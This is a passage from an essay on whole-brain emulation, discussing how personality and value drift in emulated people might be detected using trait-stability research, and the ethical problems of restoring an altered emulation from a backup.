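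Personality changes less over shorter periods. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for up to 12 years and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.80 between earlier and later trait scores. The meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) found that people's rankings on traits become more stable until young adulthood, with little further increase after about age 25. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined data on 166,971 people and found that the average level of each major trait moves by about 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations a year.

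These figures suggest that drift would be hard to detect in a single emulation. If two sets of scores correlate at r, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). For Atherton and colleagues' correlations, that is about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations of the trait, partly because questionnaires are imprecise. A copy that had moved by half a standard deviation after 12 years would look ordinary, whether the cause was a faulty learning rule or a life event such as remarriage. The range of change considered normal must also widen with time, because *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, which pools 229 studies, reports that people differ more in how they change over longer intervals.

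A fault shared by many emulations would be easier to find. If changes among 100 emulated people had a spread of 0.7 standard deviations, the uncertainty in their average change would be 0.7/√100, or 0.07. An average shift of half a standard deviation would then stand out from the quarter or so that normal ageing might produce in 12 years. The builders would know that something was wrong with the rules all the emulations used, but not which of the 100 people had been harmed most.

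Less is known about how values normally change over a lifetime than about how personality traits do. Using two long-running German studies, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that only a few studies have followed adults' values over time, and most covered three years or less. A team could therefore say roughly how much more sociable or anxious a person might become by 60, but it would have much less evidence for judging whether an emulation that gradually stopped caring about its country or its children was changing normally.

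### Restoring an emulation from a backup

Operators could save an emulation's complete state. If a copy later drifted because of a faulty learning rule, they could restore an earlier version, correct the rule and start again, so early mistakes need not be permanent.

A restored backup would drift again unless the learning rule were also corrected, and correcting the rule alone would not undo what the copy had already learned. In the choir model, someone who still attends would recover quickly, since a learning rate of 0.22 removes about half of an error in three rehearsals. But someone who left because of an exaggerated response to bad evenings would not recover, because they would get no new evidence to correct their estimate.

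Doing both would erase everything since the backup, which might include five years of friendships and work. Operators could record what the emulation saw and heard and replay it to the corrected version, but that version would have made different choices, so the recording would soon stop matching what it would have done.

All of this assumes that somebody notices the change. Performance may stay the same, as the citalopram volunteers' winnings did, and ordinary development could hide a shift in personality. Popular beliefs could also mislead people. When Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, the respondents rated personality traits as more stable than almost everything else on the list, including self-esteem and health. A family with that belief might mistake normal maturing for a software fault and ask for a restoration the emulation did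 not need.

The altered person may also object to being restored. Like the anxious person who chose to become calmer, the copy might not miss what it had lost. It would also have memories, and perhaps loving relationships, that restoration would destroy. Its operators might be unable to tell whether it refused because of the faulty learning rules or because of ordinary attachment to its own life.

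Before the scan, a person could write instructions about which changes to reverse, how large a change must be and who decides. These would work best for changes the person could foresee, such as losing interest in their children. They would be harder to apply to a gradual change in religion or politics, which the person might have gone through anyway.

Operators could also run the scan-day backup alongside the altered copy and let the two talk. The backup would have the same faulty learning rules, but they would have had little time to change it, so it would be the best available source on what the original cared about. It would also be a second person with a claim to the same life, and the operators would have to decide what happened to it afterward.
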